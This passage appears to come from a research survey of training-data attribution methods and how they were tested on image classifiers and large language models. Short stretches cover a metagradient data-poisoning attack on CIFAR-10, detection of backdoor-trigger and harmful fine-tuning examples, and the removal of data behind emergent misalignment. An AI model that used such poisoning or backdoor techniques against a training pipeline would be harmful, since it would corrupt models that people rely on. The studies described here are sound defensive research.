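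The opposite error is citing a passage that agrees with the statement but had no part in producing it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often this happens. They took answers containing a value, such as a date, that also appeared in the retrieved passages, replaced that value in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and its memory if it repeated the original.

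Of the answers that Abbas and colleagues could classify, 1.2% to 15.7% came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, this share mostly rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. For the four largest of the six models tested, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still had a citation. The share from memory also depended on how far the dates were moved. For one model, it was 4.6% when they were moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they were moved by 120 to 200 years, so some of the reliance on memory may have been a reaction to implausible text.

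Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect these answers without editing the passages and asking again. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance. They say this is because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with what it wrote. But in their test the edited passages contradicted the claim, so the checkers also missed a plain difference between two dates.

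Leave-one-out did slightly better, with scores between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's probability for the disputed value with and without the context scored 0.79 on average, which is still too unreliable for flagging individual citations. This comparison mainly measures whether the model already knew the fact, and a model can know a fact and still take it from the passage.

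A citation doesn't prove a statement true, even when the cited source both caused and supports it, because the source may be wrong. In this experiment, a model that copied the false date made a false statement with an accurate citation. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model avoided this by giving both the date in the passage and the one it had learned in training, with a note that the source seemed to be mistaken.

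## 2024 to 2025: choosing and removing training data, and near-exact attribution

Developers can also use attribution scores, which estimate how training examples help or harm performance, to choose better data for a new model or to alter an existing model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on some examples. The lab had tried choosing data this way in 2022, when it removed harmful ImageNet classes before transfer learning. In 2024 its members applied attribution to language-model pretraining, to classifiers that fail on particular groups, and to data deletion. In 2025 they worked on making the scores far more accurate.

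### Choosing text for pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers usually filter the text beforehand, and a common filter keeps pages that resemble a source people regard as good, such as Wikipedia. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, instead looked for the text that would most reduce a trained model's loss on chosen target tasks. Their method, dataset selection with datamodels, has four steps:

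1. Collect sample questions from each target task.
2. For each sample, estimate a linear datamodel that predicts a trained model's loss from the passages in its training set. The group used a version of TRAK for this.
3. Average the weights over all the samples, so that each candidate passage has one number.
4. Keep the $k$ passages with the lowest numbers, which should reduce the loss most.

Linear datamodels make this selection easy, but they don't account for redundancy, so ten near-copies of a useful passage would all score well even if one were enough.

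The candidate data came from C4, a standard collection of web text, divided into about 217 million passages of 1,024 tokens. The group first trained models with 125 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, choosing data separately for each of four tasks: reading comprehension (SQuAD), quiz questions (Jeopardy), passage completion (LAMBADA) and simple algorithm problems. Models trained on the DsDm selections matched or beat a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on random passages with ten times the compute.

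The text DsDm selected often looked poor. Two of the passages it ranked highest for SQuAD were an advertisement for leather sofas, which included a question, and a dictionary definition followed by repetitive nonsense. Engstrom and colleagues also tested two standard filters that select text similar to the target task. They chose coherent, encyclopedic prose, much closer to the Wikipedia extracts in SQuAD, but the resulting models did no better on SQuAD than models trained on random passages. Some of the passages DsDm ranked lowest contained questions and answers, and training on them was worse than training on random text. The group compares these passages to mislabelled examples.

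In a larger experiment, the group chose data for SQuAD, Jeopardy and LAMBADA together and tested the models on 15 other benchmarks. They now used the similarity filters as their designers had intended, to find text resembling a mixture of Wikipedia, books and selected web pages. At every model size up to 1.3 billion parameters, the filters did about as well as random selection or worse. The filters also failed to beat random selection when given the same three target tasks as DsDm, so the choice of targets does not explain the difference.

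DsDm raised the average accuracy of the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 36.3% to 38.3%. A model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on random text with twice the compute, also averaged 38.3%. This comparison is the basis for the claim that DsDm halves the compute needed for a given performance. The table averages the published scores of the three benchmarks in each category.

| Benchmark category | 1.3 billion parameters, DsDm | 1.3 billion, random text | 1.8 billion, random text, twice the compute |
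|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 33.0% | 27.1% | 29.3% |
| World knowledge | 34.3% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.4% | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| Language understanding | 60.5% | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| Symbolic problems | 9.4% | 9.0% | 7.2% |

Nearly all the improvement was in reading comprehension and world knowledge, the categories most like SQuAD and Jeopardy. More compute improved commonsense reasoning and language understanding, but DsDm did not. The twofold reduction in compute is therefore an average, and it depends on how well the target tasks match the benchmarks. A poor choice of target can do harm. Models trained on data chosen only for LAMBADA had less world knowledge than models trained on random text.

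The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to score the passages, which requires a gradient for every candidate from each of four 125-million-parameter models. By a rough estimate, scoring takes about three times as much compute as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model. If the twofold saving held at larger sizes, the method would start to reduce total compute at a little over two billion parameters. Engstrom and colleagues point out that scores from small models can guide the training of much larger ones, and that developers can store and reuse the scores.

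### Removing examples that harm the worst-served group

Average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) used attribution to find the training examples that most reduce worst-group accuracy, a classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst. The conference version is titled *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, where "robustness" refers to performance across groups rather than under adversarial perturbations.

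One of their datasets, CelebA-Age, contains photographs of faces labelled "young" or "old". Young women and old men outnumber young men and old women four to one, so a classifier can use gender as a clue to age. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group was 56.7%.

D3M needs group labels for a small validation set, but not for the training data. It first uses TRAK to estimate how much each training example $i$ raises or lowers the average margin of each validation group $g$, written $\tau(g)_i$. It then combines these effects into one score, giving more weight to groups with a higher loss $\ell_g$:

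$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

Finally, D3M removes every training example with a negative score and trains a new classifier. Suppose two groups have losses of 1.0 and 0.2, which give them weights of 0.69 and 0.31. A training image that lowers the first group's margin by 0.02 and raises the second's by 0.03 has a score of −0.0045. D3M would remove this image, but would keep it if the groups were weighted equally.

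Jain and colleagues tested D3M on four datasets in which a misleading clue correlates with the label. Three of them are CelebA-Blond (hair colour), Waterbirds (birds photographed against land or water) and MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). The table compares D3M with ordinary training and three other methods.

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
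|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Refitting the last layer on balanced data | Validation | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| Training on a subset with equal groups | Training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

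D3M matches methods that need much more information about the training data. It also discards less data than balancing the groups would. In CelebA-Age, balancing means removing 30,000 of the 50,000 training images, whereas D3M performed well after removing about 10,000. That is still a fifth of the dataset, which is more than the abstract's "only a small number of examples" suggests.

Many of the removed images had labelling errors, such as platinum-blond hair recorded as grey. Young people labelled as grey-haired were one of the most harmful subpopulations. Removing five such subpopulations entirely raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, less than D3M achieved, but this kind of change is easier for a person to understand and check.

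A variant, Auto-D3M, also works without the validation labels. It applies principal component analysis to the TRAK scores and treats validation examples that rely on unusual training data as a separate group. Worst-group accuracy reached 83.8% on CelebA-Blond, 81.0% on Waterbirds and 75.0% on MultiNLI, although the researchers chose the component for MultiNLI by looking at the examples. On ImageNet, the variant separated photographs of tench, a fish, by whether they also showed a person. Both versions improved worst-group accuracy on four ImageNet classes, but each class has only 50 test images.

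### Making a trained model forget

Developers sometimes have to remove data after training, for example because a person asks for deletion, a copyright holder objects or someone has tampered with the data. Retraining without the data solves this completely, but each removal requires a full training run. Machine unlearning is meant to produce a model that behaves like the retrained one, using much less computation.

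Most unlearning methods for neural networks fine-tune the model to raise its loss on the deleted examples while keeping the loss low on the rest. They have no way to determine how far the loss should rise. A model that never trained on a particular photograph of a dog might still recognise it because of similar photographs, in which case the loss should hardly change. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this the missing-targets problem and uses datamodels to supply the targets.

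If $\theta$ is the trained model's parameters, $F$ the set of deleted examples and $\beta_i(x)$ the datamodel weight of example $i$ for an input $x$, the target output is

$$h(x)=f(x;\theta)-\sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(x)$$

If the current output is 3.0 and the deleted examples' weights sum to 0.8, the target is 2.2. The method then fine-tunes the model on the deleted examples and a sample of the remaining ones, minimising the squared difference between its outputs and these targets. This difference is zero when an output reaches its target, so the fine-tuning objective doesn't push it further.

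To measure success, Georgiev and colleagues compare two distributions of margins for each input. $P_x$ comes from models retrained without the deleted data, and $Q_x$ from models after unlearning. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_x\,\|\,Q_x)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim P_x}\left[\log\frac{P_x(m)}{Q_x(m)}\right]$$

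The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. If both are normal with standard deviation 1, it is 0.5 when their means differ by 1, and 2 when they differ by 2. The researchers estimated the divergence from 100 models of each kind, for deleted, remaining and new examples. They reported the 95th percentile as well as the average, so that a method could not score well if it handled even a modest share of examples badly.

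An earlier test checks whether an attacker can distinguish deleted examples from examples the model never trained on. If unlearning reduced a model to random guessing, the model would pass that test because it would treat all inputs alike. It would fail the new test because its margins would differ from those of a retrained model.

The experiments used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and Living17. The group first took the targets from a model that had actually been retrained, which is useless in practice but tests the fine-tuning step separately. The fine-tuned models closely matched retrained ones with less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Training from scratch took more than 60% of the full training time to do as well on the deleted examples.

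Targets predicted by datamodels worked nearly as well. This method, called datamodel matching, clearly outperformed earlier fine-tuning methods, which often produced a model further from a retrained one than the original was. Datamodel matching was least accurate on some of the remaining training examples, perhaps because fine-tuning partly reversed the original model's overfitting to them.

Georgiev and colleagues used linear regression to demonstrate another advantage of matching outputs. They fitted a model with 400 parameters to 100 data points and deleted five. Almost all of the required parameter change was in directions that the other 95 points do not constrain. Gradient descent on those 95 points moves the parameters in these directions only because of regularisation, whereas matching correct outputs on the deleted points does so directly. They proved that, with small random batches,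 the expected squared error of the matching method shrinks exponentially with the number of steps $t$, while that of gradient descent shrinks no faster than $1/t^2$.

The reported compute savings are based only on the fine-tuning and exclude fitting the datamodels, which required training 1,000 to 40,000 additional networks in the group's tests. The group treats this as a one-time step whose compute can be spread over many deletion requests, which is reasonable for a service that receives thousands. A developer with one request would do better to retrain. Using TRAK instead of datamodels took about a thousandth of the compute and gave worse results, though still better than earlier methods.

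Unlearning may not need the most accurate datamodels. As the group trained more networks, the datamodels' linear datamodeling score kept rising, but the quality of unlearning began to level off. The datamodels did need to account for how deleted examples affected other examples. A simpler version, which estimated only each deleted example's effect on itself, worked for random deletions but not for sets of related images.

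The method is harder to apply to language models, because it would have to predict how a deletion changes the score of every possible next token. Georgiev and colleagues also tested only single unlearning requests. After many rounds, the model might have changed so much that the original datamodels no longer describe it.

### Differentiating through a training run

These methods work even with quite inaccurate scores, such as those from TRAK, which relies on a simplified model of training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) shows how to avoid that simplification by differentiating exactly through the whole training run. The Source method only approximates this unrolling.

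A metagradient is the gradient of a trained model's performance with respect to a choice made before training, such as the learning rate at each step, the pixels of the training images or the weight of each training example. The metagradient with respect to the example weights is exactly the influence function. Unlike the usual influence function formula, it requires no inverse Hessian and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum.

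A model with one parameter illustrates the calculation. The parameter starts at 0, and the training examples are the numbers 2 and 6. The first training step moves the parameter halfway to 2, which brings it to 1, and the second moves it halfway from there to 6, which brings it to 3.5. Each example's weight multiplies the length of its step. Raising the weight of the 6 by 1% lengthens its step of 2.5 by 0.025, so the slope for the 6 is 0.025/0.01, or 2.5. Raising the weight of the 2 by 1% lengthens its step of 1 by 0.01, but the second step halves that change to 0.005, so the slope for the 2 is 0.5.

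The slopes predict that the parameter would end at 3 without the 2 and at 1 without the 6. Both predictions are correct.

For a real network, let $s_t$ be the state of training after $t$ steps, which includes the parameters and any running averages the optimiser keeps. Each step computes $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,z)$, where $z$ is the choice of interest. If $\phi(s_T)$ is the final model's performance, the metagradient is

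$$\frac{df}{dz}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial \phi(s_T)}{\partial s_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1},z)}{\partial z}$$

The first factor is how much a change in the state after a training step affects the final result, like the halving in the example. The second is the immediate effect of $z$ on that step. An algorithm can compute all the terms by starting at the last step and working backwards, updating the first factor as it goes.

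### Replaying the run to save memory

Like any exact unrolling, working backwards requires the state before every step. In the small example, the slope for the 6 depends on the parameter's value at the start of the second step, which was 1. Standard software for computing gradients also stores the intermediate results inside each step, which would take terabytes even for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Storing only the states takes less space but is still impractical for large models. With two billion parameters and the common optimiser Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, one state takes 24 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Storing the states for 5,000 steps would take 120 terabytes.

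The lab's Replay algorithm discards most of the states and recreates them when needed. If the data order and all other sources of randomness are fixed, training again from a saved state produces exactly the same later states. Suppose a run has 1,000 states, numbered 0 to 999, and the user splits each stretch of training into ten segments:

1. Train once and save states 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
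2. Train again from state 900 and save states 900, 910 and so on up to 990.
3. Train again from state 990 and save all ten states up to 999.
4. Compute the metagradient terms for these steps in reverse order, then delete the ten states.
5. Return to state 980, recreate the next ten states, and continue in this way back to the start.

This stores at most about 30 states at a time, and the repeated steps add up to about three more training runs. In general, with $k$ segments at each level and $T$ steps, the algorithm stores about $k\log_k T$ states and repeats training about $\log_k T$ times. Using two segments instead of ten would reduce storage to about 20 states but require ten repetitions.

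Replay is exact apart from rounding error. The terms take extra computation because each training step already involves a gradient, and differentiating through a gradient takes two to three times as many operations as computing it. Engstrom and colleagues also had to use higher numerical precision than is common in training, and they lacked the specialised software that makes ordinary training fast.

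### Making training smooth

An exact slope is useful only if the result of training changes fairly smoothly with an example's weight. If performance jumps up and down as the weight falls from 1 to 0, the slope at 1 is a poor guide to the effect of removing the example. With ordinary training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore devised a test for "metasmoothness" that takes three training runs. The first uses the original data, the second adds a small random change, and the third adds twice that change. If $\Delta_j$ is the change in parameter $j$ between the first two runs, $\Delta'_j$ its change between the last two, and $d_j$ the size of its total change, the score is

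$$\hat S=\frac{\sum_j d_j\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta'_j)}{\sum_j d_j}$$

A score of 1 means every parameter moved in the same direction both times, and −1 means every parameter reversed. The group tried changes from a fixed list and kept the combination with the highest score. For an image classifier, it helped to make the network wider, reduce the scale of its final outputs, and move the layers that normalise its activations. The smoothest versions were slightly less accurate than the best ordinary ones, but metagradients changed their behaviour much more effectively.

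### Using metagradients to select and corrupt data

Engstrom and colleagues use metagradients to select training data. They start with a random training set and compute the metagradient of the loss on a target task. For a random share of the examples, they then add a copy if, according to the metagradient, adding it would lower the loss, and remove a copy if adding one would raise the loss. They retrain and repeat the process. DsDm scores every passage once, but this method computes new scores as the selection changes, so an example can lose its value once the training set contains a near-copy of it.

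The group tested the method on the smallest track of DataComp, a competition in choosing image-caption pairs for training a CLIP model. The method's lead over the previous best entry was about as large as that entry's lead over random selection. However, the target examples, which included data from the ImageNet training set, came from the same kinds of tasks as the 38 benchmarks used for scoring, so the selection was well matched to the test.

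The gains were smaller when the group chose instructions for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, the model reached 36.7% accuracy, compared with 35.2% for both the full dataset and LESS, an earlier selection method. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, it reached 42.5%, compared with 41.2% for the full dataset and 41.8% for LESS. There were signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising because the method used only a handful of target examples to adjust the counts of 270,679 training examples.

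The same calculation can also damage a model. The group repeatedly changed 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images in the direction that raised the trained classifier's loss. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same constraints. The altered images also lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% for a classifier trained with an ordinary, less smooth procedure.

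This attack resembles the search for an adversarial example, except that the attacker follows the gradient through an entire training run instead of a single prediction. It also allows much larger changes, since the altered training images can take any valid pixel values.

### MAGIC

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom used Replay for attribution. They compute the slope of one output with respect to every training example's weight, then predict the output for any other set of weights $w$ by extending those slopes in a straight line:

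$$\hat f(w)=f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=\mathbf 1}$$

Here $f(\mathbf 1)$ is the actual output after training on all the data. Removing a group sets its weights to 0, so the predicted output is $f(\mathbf 1)$ minus the sum of the group's slopes.

The researchers removed random parts of the training set, retrained with the same starting parameters and data order, and compared the actual losses with the predictions. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on 50 images, a small GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text on 50 passages, and a fine-tuned Gemma-2B on 32 MMLU questions. The baselines were TRAK and EK-FAC, an influence-function method that approximates the Hessian more carefully.

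With 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC had an average linear datamodeling score of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B it scored 0.97, while the others did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the actual size of the changes. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph.

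These scores are not comparable with TRAK's earlier 0.35 on CIFAR-10, which measured predictions for random halves of the data, averaged over several training runs. The new test also favours MAGIC. TRAK estimates average behaviour but was scored here on predicting one particular run, and some of its error comes from that mismatch. MAGIC's near-perfect scores are still remarkable, because an exact slope might not have predicted the effect of removing training examples completely.

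### One run or the average of many

Attribution for a single run helps explain why a particular model behaves as it does. A developer choosing data for the next model needs the average effect over many possible runs, which can be very different from the effect in one run. In the example with two numbers, the 2 raises the final parameter by 0.5. If training uses the numbers in the opposite order, the parameter goes from 0 to 3 and then to 2.5, so the 2 lowers it by 0.5. MAGIC would give the correct score for each order, but the average effect over the two orders would be zero.

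Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging MAGIC's predictions over many seeds would give the usual kind of attribution. This multiplies the compute required, because each seed needs its own metagradient. MAGIC's predictions can't be recovered from the usual kind, because an average does not determine the result of any one run.

Removing an example in this setting also means only setting its weight to zero, while all the other examples stay in the same batches and in the same order. A company that deletes records and shuffles the remaining data will get a different run, with seed effects that MAGIC does not predict.

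The method also requires a training run that is smooth enough and exactly repeatable. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of anything the model learned in those steps. Similarly, the two language-model experiments started from pretrained models, so the scores covered only the fine-tuning data.

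### Cost per output

MAGIC needs a separate metagradient for every output, and each one takes three to five times as long to compute as training the model. Attributing one CIFAR-10 image took 15 minutes on an A100 processor. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer for one image, but most of their computation doesn't grow with the number of images, so MAGIC loses its speed advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 images. Attributing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with MAGIC would take about 2,500 processor-hours, more than the 1,400 hours the lab spent training 300,000 networks for its half-size datamodels.

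However, the output can be any single number, including the average loss on a whole validation set. MAGIC could therefore estimate which training examples harm a particular group, as D3M does, and would need one metagradient per group. MAGIC is much less practical for explaining thousands of individual answers.

### Removing more of the data

MAGIC's predictions become less accurate as the share of removed data grows from 1% to 20%. The slopes are exact at the full training set, but they change as data is removed. In the small example, removing either number alone changes the parameter by exactly the predicted amount. The predicted value after removing both is 0.5, but the actual value is 0, because the effect of each number depends on whether the other is present.

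Ilyas and Engstrom take the near-perfect scores for small removals as a sign that MAGIC is close to the best possible linear method in that range. They tested only random removals. Removing the most influential examples could change the model more, and so lead to larger errors, even when few are removed.

A linear datamodel fitted to half-size subsets has the opposite weakness, since it has to extrapolate to the full training set. MAGIC is better suited to predicting the effect of deleting a few hundred records from a large dataset than to choosing a tenth of a web crawl. Metagradient descent can make such large changes because it alters the selection gradually and computes new slopes after each round. Each computation requires training the model and differentiating through the run.

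## 2023 to 2026: tests of training-data attribution on large language models

The Madry Lab mostly tested its attribution methods on models it could train many times, but developers of large language models can rarely afford to repeat a full pretraining run. Since 2023, researchers at Anthropic, Google and several universities have tried to trace the outputs of models with billions of parameters back to training data, and have had to check the results in other ways.

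### What becomes harder at scale

The amount of text is one difficulty. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, contains up to 15 trillion tokens. That is almost 70 times as much text as DsDm scored.

After pretraining a language model, developers usually fine-tune it on instructions and then adjust its behaviour using human feedback. Some of the training text comes from other language models, whose own data may be unknown.

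Outside researchers often can't attempt attribution because the largest developers keep their training data secret. Even when a company publishes a model's parameters, it may release only the final version. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) points out that MAGIC and Source need checkpoints saved during training. For models such as Llama and Qwen, researchers can therefore use these methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

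Checking the scores is also harder. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) requires retraining a model hundreds of times. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider this infeasible beyond fairly small language models. Many researchers instead check whether the highest-ranked documents are what a person would expect, such as documents that state the same fact. Others train the finished model a little further on those documents. Only retraining without the documents tests the counterfactual directly, and researchers have mostly done this with small models or short fine-tuning runs.

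### Influence functions for a 52-billion-parameter model

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian in a way closely related to TRAK's, and found its estimates competitive with those of much slower iterative methods.

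This is good evidence that EK-FAC computes influence functions accurately. But an influence function describes the effect of a very small change in an example's weight, so the comparison doesn't establish what a 52-billion-parameter model would have written if its developers had left the top-ranked passages out of training.

The method also takes a lot of computation for each output. Full gradients are too large to store for every passage, so a new output requires another pass through the training text. The Anthropic researchers searched only a small sample of the pretraining data, for fewer than 100 outputs.

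### TrackStar and the whole pretraining set

For *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, which has 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They then searched all of this text for the passages behind the model's answers to 5,415 factual prompts, such as which country Carleton College is in.

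Their method, TrackStar, builds on TRAK. It computes the gradient of the loss on each passage $z$, corrects and shrinks it, and compares the result with the corrected gradient for the model's answer $z_q$:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z)}{\sqrt V},\qquad \text{score}(z,z_q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(z_q)}{\|G(z)\|\,\|G(z_q)\|}$$

$V$ contains the average squared gradient for each parameter. Dividing the gradient by $\sqrt{V}$ prevents a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the comparison. $P$ is a random projection that reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers.

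The matrix $R$ corrects for curvature. The group built it partly from the gradients of the test prompts, which reduces the weight of anything the prompts have in common. Without this change, many of the top passages merely resembled the wording of the prompt. The group also divided the score by the lengths of the two vectors, because long, irrelevant passages often have large gradients.

The stored gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes. With passages of the same average length, FineWeb would need about 8,000 terabytes.

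Chang and colleagues could not retrain the model with the retrieved passages removed from its training data, so they devised a "tail-patch" test. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each fact. They also used mean reciprocal rank to measure how highly each method ranked passages that state the fact.

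| Search method, over all of C4 | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradient inner product without corrections for length or curvature | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

As in the earlier fact-tracing experiment with TRAK, keyword search was better at finding text that states a fact, and the gradient method was better at finding text that affects the model. But the tail-patch test favors TrackStar, which uses gradients from the finished model. The test's extra training step starts from that same model, so the test measures something close to what TrackStar calculates.

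The test also adds a passage at the end of training instead of leaving it out from the start. Suppose a model learned early on, from thousands of pages, that Munich is in Germany. One more such page will hardly change its answer, even though the model needed those pages together to learn the fact. Chang and colleagues suspect this effect because TrackStar found fewer relevant passages for the most common facts. Its scores are therefore better evidence of what would change the finished model than of where the model learned a fact.

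Many of the top passages supported an answer indirectly. For facts that appear between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, close to 40% of the retrieved passages stated the fact and another 40% contained at least part of one of the names in it. When the prompt asked for a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were irrelevant, including a page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in" followed by lists of languages.

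The group also traced 1,592 answers that were marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found passages that supported the model's answer, often because it was correct but missing from the answer key. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the key listed only "comedian".

### Why TRAK failed in the larger search

Chang and colleagues compared TRAK with TrackStar on a separate collection of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. When TRAK ranked only about 300 candidate sentences for each fact, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, close to the 0.42 in the original experiment. When it searched the whole collection, its mean reciprocal rank fell to 0.001, and its tail-patch score was slightly negative.

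Any method will do worse with 65,000 times as many candidates, but TrackStar still reached 0.365. Chang and colleagues mainly blame two features of TRAK: it applies its log-odds correction to a whole passage instead of to each token, and it doesn't adjust for gradient length. They also had only one 8-billion-parameter model, whereas TRAK usually needs several models to be accurate.

The log-odds may still be useful. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method that calculates TRAK's log-odds gradients separately for each token in a document and combines only the highest token scores. This improves attribution when averaging over the whole document would hide a few important words among redundant or distracting text.

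### Tests against the examples people expect

The most direct criticism came from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models, each with about 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They tested whether three gradient methods could find the examples they expected to be responsible for an output, and compared these methods with a search for examples with similar internal activations.

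One test used 20 harmful examples mixed into harmless instructions. DataInf, an influence-function method, ranked a harmful example first for 92.5% of Llama 2's harmful answers when there were 20 harmless examples. With 230, its accuracy fell to 7.3%, while the similarity search's remained at 97.7%. The similarity search also did much better at finding examples with the same backdoor trigger. All the methods did well on simple arithmetic problems.

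It is fair to expect attribution methods to find the harmful examples, because fine-tuning on them raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered from 0.24% to 90.95%, while fine-tuning only on harmless examples hardly changed the share. Another test is weaker because Li and colleagues expected the most influential examples to belong to the same category as the output, such as the same type of grammar exercise, although examples from other categories could also have helped the model. But when the group fine-tuned new models on the examples each method had selected, the similarity search still gave better results on two of the three datasets.

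Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. Practical methods approximate the inverse Hessian badly, so they may do little more than compare gradients. The influence-function formula also assumes that fine-tuning has converged, which may not be true. Their most fundamental objection is that a change in parameters doesn't reliably indicate a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless examples moved the parameters by about the same distance but had very different effects on safety.

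This last argument is unconvincing. The influence-function formula multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the output, so it accounts for the direction of the change as well as its size. Two changes of equal size can have very different effects if they go in different directions. The experiments are good evidence against the three approximations tested, which did not include TRAK, but they don't rule out influence functions in general.

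DATE-LM, a benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, covers more tasks. They evaluated eight methods on three uses of attribution: selecting training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and finding the evidence for a fact. They did not test TRAK, but they did test LESS, which also uses random projections of gradients. No method was best on every task, and on some tasks a simple classifier or text search matched or beat attribution.

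For the toxicity task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a harder version, they added safe refusals of toxic requests. These refusals resemble the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. Attribution methods did substantially worse on this version, so a developer who removed the highest-ranked examples might delete the data that makes a model safe.

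The data-selection tasks involve training on the chosen examples, but the pretraining version lasts only 200 steps. The other tasks compare rankings with labels. *DataDignity* (2026) reports a more controlled test of this kind, in which researchers trained nine models further on fabricated articles and then asked the models about those articles. Invented facts make it much clearer which document a model learned from, but finding that document doesn't measure how the answer would change without it in the training data.

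### Tests that retrain language models

The strongest retraining results support MAGIC, the lab's near-exact method. Quirke and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation EleutherAI, reimplemented it in their software library, Bergson. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on random subsets, and measured each method's LDS on 50 test passages. MAGIC scored 0.98, Source 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. The group independently reproduced MAGIC's main result, though only for fine-tuning a small model. TrackStar's low score is consistent with its heavy compression of gradients, which also makes it practical for very large datasets.

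Quirke and colleagues also tested MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had removed text about dangerous biology from its training data. They fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly text on that subject, and used MAGIC to estimate how much each token helped the model on a biosecurity test. When they retrained the model without the top 10% of tokens, its loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This shows that MAGIC can find important data in a fairly large model. But random removal is a weak baseline, and a classifier that looks for biological terms would have been a more demanding comparison.

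In 2025, Bergson developer Louis Jaburi and colleagues used the library to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave more generally. No single correct answer defines this behaviour, so the researchers had a second language model score several of the model's answers and attributed those scores to the training data. Removing the data that attribution identified reduced the misbehaviour about as much as using WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, and sometimes more.

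### Faster calculations

*DATTRI-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that attributes outputs to training data 3.2 times as fast, on average, as its fastest competitor. The library can handle models with up to 110 billion parameters on four H200 graphics processors.

Much of the gain comes from how the library represents gradients. The gradient for one layer is a large matrix, but it can also be stored as two short vectors for each token, whose products add up to the matrix. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while the vectors for a passage of 512 tokens have only 4.2 million. Comparing many passages can still be quicker with full matrices, so the library estimates which form will be faster for each layer and operation and uses that one.

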